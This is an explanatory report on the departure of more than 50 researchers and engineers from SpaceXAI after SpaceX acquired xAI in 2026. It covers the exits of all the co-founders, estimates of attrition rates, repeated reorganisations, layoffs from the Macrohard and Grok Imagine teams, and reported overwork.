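# The departure of more than 50 researchers and engineers from SpaceXAI after the xAI merger

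## How xAI became part of SpaceX

SpaceXAI is the artificial intelligence unit of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. It makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Until February 2026 the unit was a separate company, xAI, which Musk also controlled. In May 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since SpaceX took over xAI. Some had resigned, and the company had laid off or fired others.

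### xAI, Grok and X

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others. Its stated goal was a "truth seeking" AI with a "rebellious streak" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023, and three more major versions had followed by the middle of 2026. People use Grok on its own website, in phone apps and on the social network X, with paid tiers for heavier use. Businesses can pay to connect their own software to the models. Shortly before the merger, some countries blocked Grok for producing sexualised deepfake images of women.

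Much of the public information about the business comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus filed on 1 June ahead of its stock market listing. A prospectus is partly a sales document, and this one uses many superlatives, but SpaceX can be held legally liable for false figures in it.

Going by those figures, xAI was almost as much a construction business as a research laboratory. It built a data centre named Colossus in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had the first cluster of about 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs) running in 122 days. A second site nearby, Colossus II, had its first cluster running in 91 days. Together the two sites provide about one gigawatt of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The engineers who design and train Grok work in Palo Alto, California.

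In March 2025, xAI bought Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, for $33 billion, paying entirely in its own shares. X gives Grok an audience, since the chatbot is built into the app, and a constant supply of new text. SpaceX put that supply at roughly 350 million posts a day. The figure overstates how much people write, because the company's definition covers reposts and exchanges with Grok and may include AI-generated posts.

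### The merger

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion, a fifth of the combined total. xAI became a SpaceX subsidiary, and its employees' shares converted to SpaceX stock.

Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI and controlled both, so nobody negotiated these prices at arm's length. He had also controlled both xAI and X a year earlier. The closest thing to an outside check on xAI's value was its recent $20 billion funding round, but $2 billion of that came from Tesla, which Musk also runs.

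When one person controls both companies in a merger, the buyer restates its past accounts as if the companies had already been combined. SpaceX's 2025 figures therefore include xAI and X, although SpaceX owned neither that year. The figures include an operating loss of $6.4 billion in AI.

Musk's stated reason for combining the rocket company with a chatbot maker was to build data centres in orbit. In the announcement on SpaceX's website, Musk argued that power supplies on Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term. Satellites in suitable orbits get almost constant sunlight, so Musk reasoned that chips in orbit would run on solar power at little operating cost, and that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute. Telecompetitor reported that the plan called for a constellation of a million satellites, with 100 gigawatts of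 new capacity a year and eventually a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year.

SpaceX assumed satellites that carry a little over 100 kilowatts of compute per metric ton, so launching 100 gigawatts a year would mean putting about a million tons into orbit annually. That is some 135 times the roughly 7,400 tons the company had put into orbit in total from its first successful launch in 2008 to the end of March 2026. Starship, the large rocket meant for the job, is designed to carry 100 tons per flight, which implies about 10,000 flights a year. As of June, it had made 12 test flights and had not yet delivered a payload to orbit.

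The stated reason for the merger was a project at least two years away and not yet proven to work. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it expected to start deploying the computing satellites as early as 2028, but warned that orbital computing might never become commercially viable.

Gerut noticed that Musk's post announcing the merger did not mention the chatbot Grok. One blog post does not show all of a company's intentions, and SpaceX later described Grok at length to investors. But the people who trained Grok learned very little from the announcement about what would happen to their work, while learning that they now belonged to a company that also had rockets, satellites and a coming stock market listing to manage.

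### From xAI to SpaceXAI, and perhaps SpaceXSI

The business kept the name xAI at first. The name SpaceXAI appeared in early May (Tesla North, *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand*, 2026), around the same time as a deal to rent Colossus to Anthropic, the rival AI company that makes the Claude models. In its June prospectus, SpaceX still used "xAI" as the short form for the legal entity X.AI Holdings LLC. The new name became official on 6 July, along with a new logo, and the company announced the change on X (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

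Everyone in The Information's count had therefore left before the unit formally took the name SpaceXAI. Dividing the names at the merger still makes sense, with xAI referring to the independent company and SpaceXAI to the unit inside SpaceX.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Five days later, a user on X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed in a one-line reply. Reuters reported this in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Musk had given no date and that the unit's own account still used the old name.

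SpaceX renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence" in the third-quarter results it published on 20 October, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The segment covers Grok, X and the rental of computing capacity to other companies, and its name in the accounts does not establish what the unit itself is called. SpaceXAI is the latest name with a confirmed date of adoption. It is unclear whether SpaceXSI had replaced it by December.

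### How a company builds a model like Grok

Which employees left matters partly because of their roles. Companies build large language models in stages, usually with a different team for each, and people from one team cannot always fill a gap in another.

Engineers first collect text, computer code, images and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. Grok's builders can use public posts from X, within some limits.

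Pretraining comes next and is normally the largest stage. The software shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model with a broad command of language and facts but no set way of responding. It will continue a text, but it may or may not answer a question.

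A full pretraining run can occupy a large cluster for weeks or months, so teams first test their choices on small models and estimate how the results will carry over to a large one. A bad estimate is expensive, and much of the skill comes from experience that nobody has written down. In June SpaceX was training its next major model, Grok-5, at Colossus II and expected future generations to reach several trillion parameters.

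Post-training makes the raw model usable. In fine-tuning, engineers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the software strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts, such as code that passed its tests or replies that human raters preferred. Post-training can improve a model greatly, but it works with the abilities the model gained in pretraining.

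Throughout this process, teams test the model on fixed sets of problems, look for dangerous or embarrassing behaviour, and compare it with rivals. SpaceX often cites Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked. Such scores help in comparing models but are only a rough guide to everyday usefulness. Product teams then put the finished model into apps and business services, and keep it fast and affordable for users.

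Some teams specialise in a particular use of the model. A coding team makes models that write, correct and run software. Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether a program works. Coding is also central to Macrohard, a project with Tesla to build AI agents that operate computers as an office worker would. The project's eventual aim is a software company operated entirely by AI.

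World-model teams train models to predict how an environment changes, including in response to someone's actions. Video generators such as Grok Imagine, which made clips of up to 15 seconds in mid-2026, pose a related problem because objects in a clip must move plausibly. The problem is harder for a world model used in a game or robot, which must stay consistent while the player or machine keeps intervening.

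The voice team makes Grok Voice, which lets people speak with Grok in real time. Delay is the main problem, because a pause that nobody notices in a text chat is awkward in speech. Businesses can use the same technology to build telephone agents that recognise speech in several languages and look up information during a call.

### Main dates in 2026

- 2 February: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- April: SpaceX obtains an option to buy Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool.
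- Early May: the SpaceXAI name appears, and SpaceX agrees to rent computing capacity to Anthropic.
- 7 May: an organisation chart from The Information shows that every co-founder of xAI except Musk has left.
- May: The Information reports the departure of more than 50 researchers and engineers.
- June: SpaceX lists its shares on the stock market.
- By the end of June: SpaceX agrees to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.
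- 6 July: xAI officially becomes SpaceXAI.
- July: SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5, its largest model up to then.
- Early August: SpaceX publishes its first results as a public company, which, as Fortune (2026) explained, frees earlier shareholders to start selling.
- 4 October: Musk announces the name SpaceXSI, without a date.
- 20 October: SpaceX reports its first operating profit as a public company, with AI under the heading "Super Intelligence".

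## Who left, and how the departures were counted

The count comes from Theo Wayt, a journalist at The Information, who reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on the Grok models had left since SpaceX acquired xAI in February. It includes layoffs, firings and voluntary departures, but not the departures of xAI's co-founders. Wayt attributed the figure to several unnamed people with knowledge of the moves.

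### What the figure of 50 covers

The total is more reliable for having several sources, but outsiders cannot check it because it came without a list of names. The sources could also count only the departures they had heard of, so "more than 50" is best read as an uncertain minimum.

The total combines layoffs, firings for poor work or conduct, and resignations. Fifty resignations would suggest that the staff had lost faith in the company, while 50 layoffs would suggest that the company wanted a smaller or different staff. A breakdown would help, although these groups are hard to separate at a company run by Musk. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk focuses on a problem, people leave either because he fires them or because life becomes so miserable that they quit.

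Some retellings implied that everyone in the count had left for another company. Ashraf (2026) opened *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta*, a summary on the investor site Stocktwits, by saying that the 50 had left to join other technology firms. Ashraf also wrote that Meta, Thinking Machines Lab and Anthropic were known to have hired about 20 in all, and that the total included people who had been laid off or fired.

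The figure covers only people who worked on the models, so it excludes finance and legal staff, the crews who build data centres, and X employees who had nothing to do with Grok. It starts at the merger, so it also leaves out anyone who quit in January. Because it counts departures without subtracting new hires, it cannot show how much smaller the Grok teams had become by May.

### The co-founders

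All 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. News reports gave different totals, partly because they appeared at different times and partly because some counted Musk as a founder.

| When they left | Co-founders | Total gone |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | 1 |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | 2 |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | 3 |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | 4 |
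| 9–10 February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba | 6 |
| By mid-March 2026 | Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | 9 |
| By late March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | 11 |

Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported on 11 February that half of the 12 founders had left, or six of the 11 other than Musk. A month later, Fortune (2026) put the total at nine of those 11. Its article mentioned two exits in the previous week and two in February, which with the four earlier ones make eight, and Pohlen is the ninth. By May, Ashraf was reporting that all 11 had left, which agrees with the organisation chart that The Information updated on 7 May.

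Four of the 11 left before SpaceX owned the company. Kosic had overseen infrastructure, and Yang left for health reasons. The other seven left within about two months of the merger and are not in the count of 50. Including them would bring the number of model builders lost since February to at least 57.

Those seven had run some of the main technical teams. Wu led the work on reasoning, and Ba led research and safety. Nolan dated Wu's announcement to Monday 9 February, a few hours before Ba's on Tuesday, but Wayt dated it to early Tuesday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a post made late on Monday evening in California would be dated Tuesday in New York.

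The next dated departure was that of Zhang, who oversaw Grok's image generation product and announced the exit on Thursday 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 described Zhang and Dai as early core figures in charge of Grok Code and Grok Imagine in *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026).

### The other known departures

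The public record is much less complete for staff below the founders. Most of the early names came from employees' own posts on X. Nolan found that at least six researchers besides Wu and Ba, including Hang Gao, had announced their departures in the weeks up to 11 February. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* counted at least seven departures among technical staff since the start of the year, but added that xAI had not confirmed that these people had left or that they had worked there. By 16 March, Fortune was reporting that about a dozen senior engineers had left.

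These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. They also include departures from both before and after the merger. Vahid Kazemi, one of the researchers in Newser's seven, told NBC about quitting just before SpaceX acquired xAI. That departure is part of xAI's troubles in early 2026, but it does not count toward The Information's 50.

About a dozen departures had become public by mid-March, and a few of those were probably too early to qualify. Most of the 50 must have left either in the next two months or earlier without press coverage. Both are plausible. Reporters cover a co-founder's exit but may miss an engineer two or three levels down who only updates a LinkedIn profile.

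Haotian Liu of the image team, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left in March, around the same time as Zhang. Juntang Zhuang's exit affected the pretraining team.

xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April, The Information reported alongside its organisation chart. Armstrong was not a researcher or engineer and so is not counted among the 50, but the departure continued a run of executive changes that began before the merger. Nolan listed a finance chief, a general counsel and a head of product engineering among the executives who left xAI in the year to February 2026. Armstrong was thus the second finance chief to leave in little more than a year, this time when the company was about to list its shares.

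The leaders of the coding, world models and Grok voice teams also left in early May. Ashraf relayed this from The Information's report without naming them. If 字母榜 was right that Zhang and Dai had led Grok Code, the coding team lost its leadership twice in about two months.

Many experienced people stayed. In mid-June, 字母榜 named seven core engineers still at the company, including Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Bill Yuchen Lin. The list was not meant to be complete, because the article was about Chinese engineers who stood to gain from SpaceX's stock market listing.

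### How large a share of the staff left

Losing 50 people in a year would be a crisis for a team of 100 but normal for a company of several thousand. Analysts therefore compare companies by attrition rate, which is the number of people who leave in a period divided by the number employed, usually scaled up to a year.

The merger took effect on 2 February, and Ashraf's summary of the count appeared 101 days later, on 14 May. Wayt's sources may have stopped counting a little earlier, which would make the true rate slightly higher. If they stopped on 7 May, for instance, a yearly rate of 18% would rise to about 19%.

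The number of staff is harder to establish. SpaceX's *有価証券届出書* (2026), the securities registration statement it filed in Japan on 27 May, gives a total of more than 22,000 full-time employees worldwide on 31 March 2026, but its section on employees has no separate figure for the AI business. Even a figure for xAI could include people who sell advertising or moderate posts, because xAI had owned X since March 2025.

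Ashraf, citing The Information, reported that xAI had a total of 200 researchers in late 2025, the only published figure close to the number of model builders. The table shows exactly 50 departures as a share of staffs of different sizes. The staff sizes of 500 and 1,000 are assumptions, included to show how the share changes.

| Staff | Whom the figure covers | Left in 101 days | Per year, simple | Per year, compounded |
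|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | xAI researchers, late 2025 | 25% | 90% | 65% |
| 500 | Assumed | 10% | 36% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Assumed | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| 22,000 | All of SpaceX, March 2026 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The simple yearly rate multiplies the share of staff who left in 101 days by 365/101, or about 3.6. It works well for small shares but badly for large ones, since losing a quarter of the original staff every 101 days would leave no one after 404 days. The compounded rate assumes that the same fraction of the remaining staff leaves in each period. If the share who left in 101 days is *s*, the compounded yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *s*)^(365/101). Both rates assume that people keep leaving at the same pace, which is doubtful straight after a merger.

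The row for all of SpaceX is useless for judging what happened to Grok, because it compares the loss of model builders with a workforce that mostly builds rockets and satellites. The first row's base is too narrow, since its 200 people are researchers, whereas the 50 who left were researchers and engineers. If half of those who left were engineers not included in the 200, the loss of researchers was 12.5%, not 25%. Adding the seven co-founders to the 50 raises the count to 57, or 28.5% of 200.

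Later layoffs suggest that the technical staff was well above 200. The company laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of that team, so the team had fewer than about 120 people. A staff of 200 could hardly include a product team near that size and also cover pretraining, reasoning, coding and voice. This is weak evidence, because the company could have hired many of the team after the spring. Still, a loss of about one model builder in ten over 101 days looks more likely than one in four.

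### Comparison with other acquisitions and laboratories

People often leave after a takeover. The best-known measurement of this is *Predictable Exodus* (2018), by J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar at the Wharton School. Kim used US Census Bureau records, which link workers to their employers, to compare employees of high-tech start-ups bought by larger firms with people the buyers had hired in the ordinary way. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

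Kim's explanation was that acquired workers, unlike ordinary recruits, did not choose to work for their new employer. Some had picked a start-up because they did not want to work for a large company.

If departures were spread evenly over the year, a 33% annual loss among acquired workers would come to about 10.5% in 101 days, and a 12% loss among ordinary hires to about 3.5%. Fifty departures would match the first rate if the Grok teams had about 480 people, and the second if they had about 1,440. SpaceXAI therefore lost a larger share of its staff than is typical after a start-up acquisition only if those teams had fewer than about 480 people. Departures after a takeover are probably concentrated in the early months, so the typical loss over the first 101 days would be above 10.5% and SpaceXAI would compare somewhat better.

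The comparison is also imperfect because xAI was far larger and richer than most start-ups that get bought, and its staff had the same boss before and after the deal. Anyone who objected to working for Musk already had a reason to leave, which on Kim's account should have made the merger less of a shock than most. Kim's method does suit the SpaceXAI figure in one respect, because employment records of this kind, like The Information's total, don't separate resignations from dismissals.

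A second comparison is with rival laboratories. The venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2025) used career data to estimate the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Converted in the same way, these figures imply that between 3% and 6% of staff leave in 101 days.

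SpaceXAI lost about 5% of its relevant staff if that staff numbered 1,000, which is similar to the rate at OpenAI or Meta, and about 10% if it numbered 500, which is well above the rate at all four companies. Small differences mean little because SignalFire followed recent hires across whole companies, while Wayt's sources counted model builders of any seniority. SignalFire's data also predate the bidding war for AI researchers in the summer of 2025, which may have raised turnover everywhere.

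A departure rate counts every leaver equally, whatever their seniority. In the same 101 days, the company lost every remaining founder and the heads of three product teams, which does not usually happen when a laboratory loses 5% of its staff through ordinary turnover. Nolan, writing when only six founders had gone, noted that researchers often move between AI companies but judged the scale of the exits at xAI unusual. The seniority of the people who left supports that judgement better than the figure of 50 does.

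### Departures after May

The largest later count comes from The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which reported that SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people from the Grok Imagine team within about a week. The layoffs probably happened no earlier than October, since the article used the group's new name, "Super Intelligence". Zhang had overseen Grok Imagine until March.

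One week of layoffs removed more people than the minimum Wayt had reported for the first three months after the merger. The two figures measure different things, since the company laid off all 60 and some of them may not have been researchers or engineers. Adding both figures to the seven co-founders gives at least 117 known departures since February, not counting anyone else who left after mid-May.

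## The reorganisations and dismissals

The company began removing people within days of the merger. On Wednesday 11 February 2026, Musk wrote on X that xAI had reorganised a few days earlier to improve its "speed of execution", and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Field (2026) reports in *Two more xAI co-founders are among those leaving after the SpaceX merger* that Musk also posted a 45-minute recording of the all-hands meeting that explained the new structure.

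It is unclear whether the reorganisation caused that week's departures or resulted from them. Babu and Hu reported for Reuters that the co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba both said they had resigned. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) placed the restructuring after their exits. Musk dated it slightly earlier, and if he is right, Wu and Ba may have left because of it.

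### The four units

Musk divided xAI into four units that would each build one kind of product, with infrastructure teams supplying all of them with software and computing. Babu and Hu named the four leaders. The fullest account of each unit's planned work is a machine-generated transcript of the meeting, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), which garbles several speakers' names.

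Aman Madaan led Grok Main and Voice, which combined the teams behind the main chatbot and its speech. The unit wanted Grok to complete whole office tasks, such as making a slide deck, as well as answer questions. Musk thought the usual public tests were a poor guide to usefulness, so he wanted experts in medicine, law, engineering and other fields to judge whether Grok's answers were correct and useful.

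Manuel Kroiss, a co-founder, led coding and machine learning infrastructure, the software that keeps training runs going across very many chips. Presenters called coding one of the company's highest priorities, partly because a good coding model could help build the next one. Musk expected Grok Code to be "state of the art" within two to three months. He added that by the end of the year, AI might skip programming languages and write the instructions that a processor executes.

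Another co-founder, Guodong Zhang, took charge of Imagine, the image and video generator. Its team had started from nothing six months earlier. Team members told the meeting that people were making close to 50 million videos a day with Imagine and had made 6 billion images in the past 30 days, compared with the 1 billion Google had reported for its Nano Banana tool. The Imagine figures were the company's own counts. The team expected to be able to generate videos of 10 or 20 minutes in one go by the end of the year.

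Toby Pohlen, also a co-founder, led Macrohard, the AI agent project. Musk wanted it to eventually emulate any company whose output is digital. He said it would probably become xAI's most important project, which was why the company had painted "Macrohard" on the roof of its training cluster.

Grok's companions, chatbot characters meant to keep users company, did not get their own unit. They had drawn less engagement than xAI expected and had frustrated Musk, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The company later closed the project.

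### Musk's case for the cuts

Musk told staff that a technology company's position at a given moment matters less than its "velocity and acceleration". xAI was two and a half years old, and its rivals were older and larger and had started with more money. Such a company can still win if it improves faster than the others. On this reasoning, a reorganisation that speeds up the work is worth doing even if some good people leave as a result.

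The meeting provided some evidence that small teams could move fast. The voice team said it had built its first model in six months, largely without audio specialists. About 15 people had worked on pretraining for Grok 3, perhaps seven of them on the training system itself. If so few people can do so much, the number who leave is a poor measure of how much the company has lost, and people in the wrong jobs may slow everyone down.

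The same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because when seven people understand a training system, each holds much of what the company knows about it. An infrastructure engineer recalled that the software had failed at around 30,000 chips and that nearly half of it had to be rewritten before it could run on 100,000. An outside replacement would not have had that experience.

Musk also gave a gentler reason: some people who do well in a start-up's early stage are less suited to the later one. A few dozen people can run a start-up by talking to each other, but several hundred need more structure. This pattern is familiar in growing companies and implies no failure by either side. Musk thanked those who had left for getting xAI this far.

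A month later, on Thursday 12 March, Musk gave a harsher explanation, writing that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that a complete rebuild was under way. He compared this with what Tesla had gone through earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

The comparison has some force because Musk's companies have recovered from bad positions before. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* notes that Tesla was months from insolvency when it launched the Model 3, and that SpaceX had three rocket failures before its fourth mission succeeded.

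But Tesla and SpaceX come to mind because they survived, so they don't show how often such rebuilding works. The Next Web also doubted that the pattern would hold for an AI laboratory, whose competition changes every few months. A language model released a year late has to compete with much better ones, whereas a rocket that flies a year late can still be the cheapest way to orbit.

### The reviews by SpaceX and Tesla executives

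Musk sent managers from SpaceX and Tesla into xAI between the two explanations, or at about the same time as the second. The Financial Times reported that these "fixers" had audited xAI and dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate. Reuters relayed the report in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026) and received no immediate reply from SpaceX.

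Such an audit was one of the benefits xAI could expect from the merger. SpaceX has a reputation for engineering discipline, and outsiders may notice waste that a founding team has grown used to. But outsiders are probably better at judging whether an engineer's software works than whether a research idea that has not yet produced results was worth trying.

Zhang lost the leadership of Imagine during this round. The Financial Times reported that Musk blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and took away Zhang's main duties, and that Zhang then told colleagues about leaving. Kroiss led the coding product, but Zhang seems to have worked on it too, which may explain the blame. In the transcript of the February meeting, a presenter whose name appears as "Gone", apparently Guodong Zhang, described working on coding in a pair with its leader. Zhang therefore seems to have lost Imagine,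 which was successful, because of the weak coding product.

Musk removed the duties but Zhang announced the departure, so the exit was neither clearly a firing nor clearly a resignation.

Coding was the company's main worry by then. At a conference that week, Musk said that Grok was behind in coding, and xAI staff told the Financial Times that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 29 days had passed since the all-hands meeting where Musk had allowed two to three months for Grok Code to catch up, so the dismissals came well before the deadline. Staff complained that the upheaval was damaging morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential. If they were right, that is a direct argument against a reorganisation meant to increase speed.

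The cuts went beyond coding. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported that xAI had shed dozens of employees between February and April and had cut parts of the Imagine and Macrohard teams. It had also let go of several recruiters, although Musk was publicly promising to contact strong candidates whom xAI had once turned away.

### The pause of Macrohard

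Two people who ran the Macrohard project left in February, and Pohlen, who took over from them, left after 16 days, according to Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls*. That would be 27 February if counted from the all-hands meeting. Nearly two dozen engineers also left Macrohard or moved to other teams. The Information's count of more than 50 departures presumably includes some of them, but it excludes those who only changed teams.

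By mid-March the project was reportedly on "pause", a month after Musk had said it was probably the most important one in the long run. Molla also mentioned an apparent hiring freeze in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*. At the February meeting, Pohlen's colleagues had asked staff to search their phone books for people to recruit.

There may have been a technical reason to pause Macrohard. Tesla was speeding up work on a similar agent, Digital Optimus. Molla wrote that Macrohard learned from screenshots and worked step by step, while Tesla's system handled information in real time, much as its driving software does. In February the Macrohard team had promised a real-time emulator of a human at a computer, so Tesla's approach was arguably closer to the original goal. If Musk chose the better design, the pause was reasonable. Macrohard survived as a joint project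 with Tesla.

That reading doesn't explain the staffing. Musk also runs Tesla and could have compared the two projects before giving Macrohard a new leader and its own quarter of the company. The order of events seems more consistent with Macrohard losing its people before it lost priority, though Business Insider also reported that Musk had criticised its progress and that it had struggled to scale up.

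### Michael Nicolls takes over

In April, SpaceX put Michael Nicolls, the senior vice president who ran its Starlink satellite internet service, in charge of xAI. He took the title of president, a person with knowledge of the change told Business Insider. Until then, Musk had at times managed dozens of people directly.

Nicolls announced another reorganisation in a memo to staff, effective immediately. Nicolls wrote that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its compute was "embarrassingly low". This probably means that training runs were using only a small part of the chips' capacity. Nicolls planned to improve training performance significantly within two months.

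Most of the new structure followed the stages of building a model. Pretraining, post-training and tooling each got a head, and a single product team took over Grok Main, Grok Voice and Grok Imagine. Several posts went to SpaceX managers or recent hires. Separate units for each product can work without waiting for one another, but each needs its own experts in model training. The departures could be one reason for the change, since a company that has just lost many of its experts may do better to pool those who remain.

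The February structure had lasted about two months. The table sets the four units beside their position after the memo.

| Unit | Leader in February | What became of the leader | The unit in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Main and Voice | Aman Madaan | Moved to model tooling | Part of the single product team |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss | Left by late March | New head of post-training for Grok Code |
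| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Left on 12 March | Part of the product team, with two new heads of model training |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | Left after 16 days | No leader in Business Insider's account of the changes |

### How Musk's account fits the record

Three of these four leaders left within seven weeks of Musk picking them to run a structure designed for a larger company, so his remark about early and late stages cannot explain their departures. Either Musk misjudged them or they did not want the jobs on the terms they got. The remark may still be true of less senior people who left in February, since almost nothing is public about why most of them left.

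The explanation that xAI was "not built right" is more convincing. Engineers can measure the fault in training performance that Nicolls complained about, and it would slow every product at once. But Nicolls was a new manager, and new managers have a reason to stress the problems they inherit. The March explanation is also hard to reconcile with Musk's statements at the February meeting that xAI was moving faster than any other company and that "No one's even close". The reviews may have changed his mind in between. Still, Musk had run xAI from the beginning and had chosen the February structure, so the people who left were not the only ones responsible. By The Next Web's count, this was at least the second time Musk had declared that xAI needed rebuilding.

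The results by the summer do not support the argument from speed. The Information, citing five insiders, reported that in mid-August Musk told the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had just bought, that xAI had "fallen behind". Pearl (2026) summarised the report in *Not 'Used to Losing'* and interpreted the purchase as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Musk's deadline for a state-of-the-art Grok Code had passed in May.

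Six months after a reorganisation meant to make xAI the fastest company in the field, Musk told new employees that it had lost ground. He was giving them a pep talk and had reason to dwell on the gap they were supposed to close. No one can know how xAI would have done had it kept its February staff, as it was already behind in coding before most of the cuts.

### The Grok Imagine layoffs

The largest known cut came in November, when the company laid off around 60 people from Imagine, The Information reported. The team had already lost its leader and part of its staff. TMTPost's brief *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, dated 13 November, added that the company had kept a few people to run the product, which remained open to users. The product's future was uncertain without a dedicated team, and the group was moving its resources to coding tools and Grok Bot, an AI agent.

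This decision differed from those in March, when the company said it was rebuilding teams whose work had disappointed Musk. In February, by contrast, Musk had cited the Imagine team as proof of xAI's speed and promised to do "the same thing with coding". He had also predicted that most of the world's AI compute would go to real-time video and that xAI would lead in it. By the middle of the year, Imagine's clips still ran to no more than 15 seconds, while the team had forecast 10 or 20 minutes for December.

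Computing costs are a likely explanation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, while Anthropic and Google were paying billions to rent the company's chips. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and SpaceX could not use the chips running Imagine for its coding models or rent them to a competitor.

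## Working hours, deadlines and other reasons for resigning

Some of the people in The Information's count resigned, but few have explained why under their own names. Most of the reported reasons come from unnamed insiders talking about their colleagues. In February, Nolan said the exact reasons were unclear but mentioned reports of tension inside xAI over the pace of product development and the technical demands on staff.

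### Long hours and changing bosses

Overwork is the most widely reported reason. Ashraf, summarising The Information's article, wrote that a culture of extreme overwork had "likely contributed" to the exits. That is a judgement about causes, and no one has published a count of the reasons departing staff gave.

In March, people inside the company told the Financial Times that staff were quitting because they were burnt out, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*. The Next Web reported that insiders blamed both burnout and Musk's management style. Insiders can see how late their colleagues work, but they usually have only a colleague's word for why that person resigned, and exhaustion may be easier to admit to than a better offer elsewhere.

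Insiders at Tesla and xAI had already described punishing hours and sudden changes of plan in an earlier Financial Times report, which The Daily Beast summarised in *Elon Musk's Tech-Bro Grudge Is Driving His Company Into Turmoil*. Some also objected to Musk's politics. Several said that his rivalry with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made the workload worse.

Long hours were not unique to Musk's companies. Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more, which means over 11 hours a day without a day off, were becoming the norm across AI start-ups.

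Long hours alone cannot explain why so many people left between February and May if the hours were already long before the merger, and long at other start-ups too. Something else probably made staff less willing to put up with them. Each round of cuts may have left more work for those who remained, and the merger was a natural time to leave, partly for financial reasons.

Repeated changes of leadership are another reported reason, which outsiders can partly check. An engineer who had worked on Grok's voice since January would have joined Aman Madaan's new unit in February, moved into a single product team under different management in April, and seen the head of voice leave in May. New managers may drop half-finished work, and staff have to prove themselves to them again.

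The changes continued after the period covered by The Information's count. On 8 June, an internal note announced that Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, would replace Diego Pasini as head of the human data team, which includes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science (Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026)).

### Deadlines for training models

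An unnamed source also said that the company's deadlines for training models were unrealistic and led it to cut corners on Grok. This claim is more reliable if the source ran training jobs and saw this first-hand than if they worked on a product team and mostly heard about it from others.

Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that he sets the most aggressive deadline he thinks a team has a 50% chance of meeting, and that he expects to be late half the time. He reasons that work expands to fill whatever time a schedule allows.

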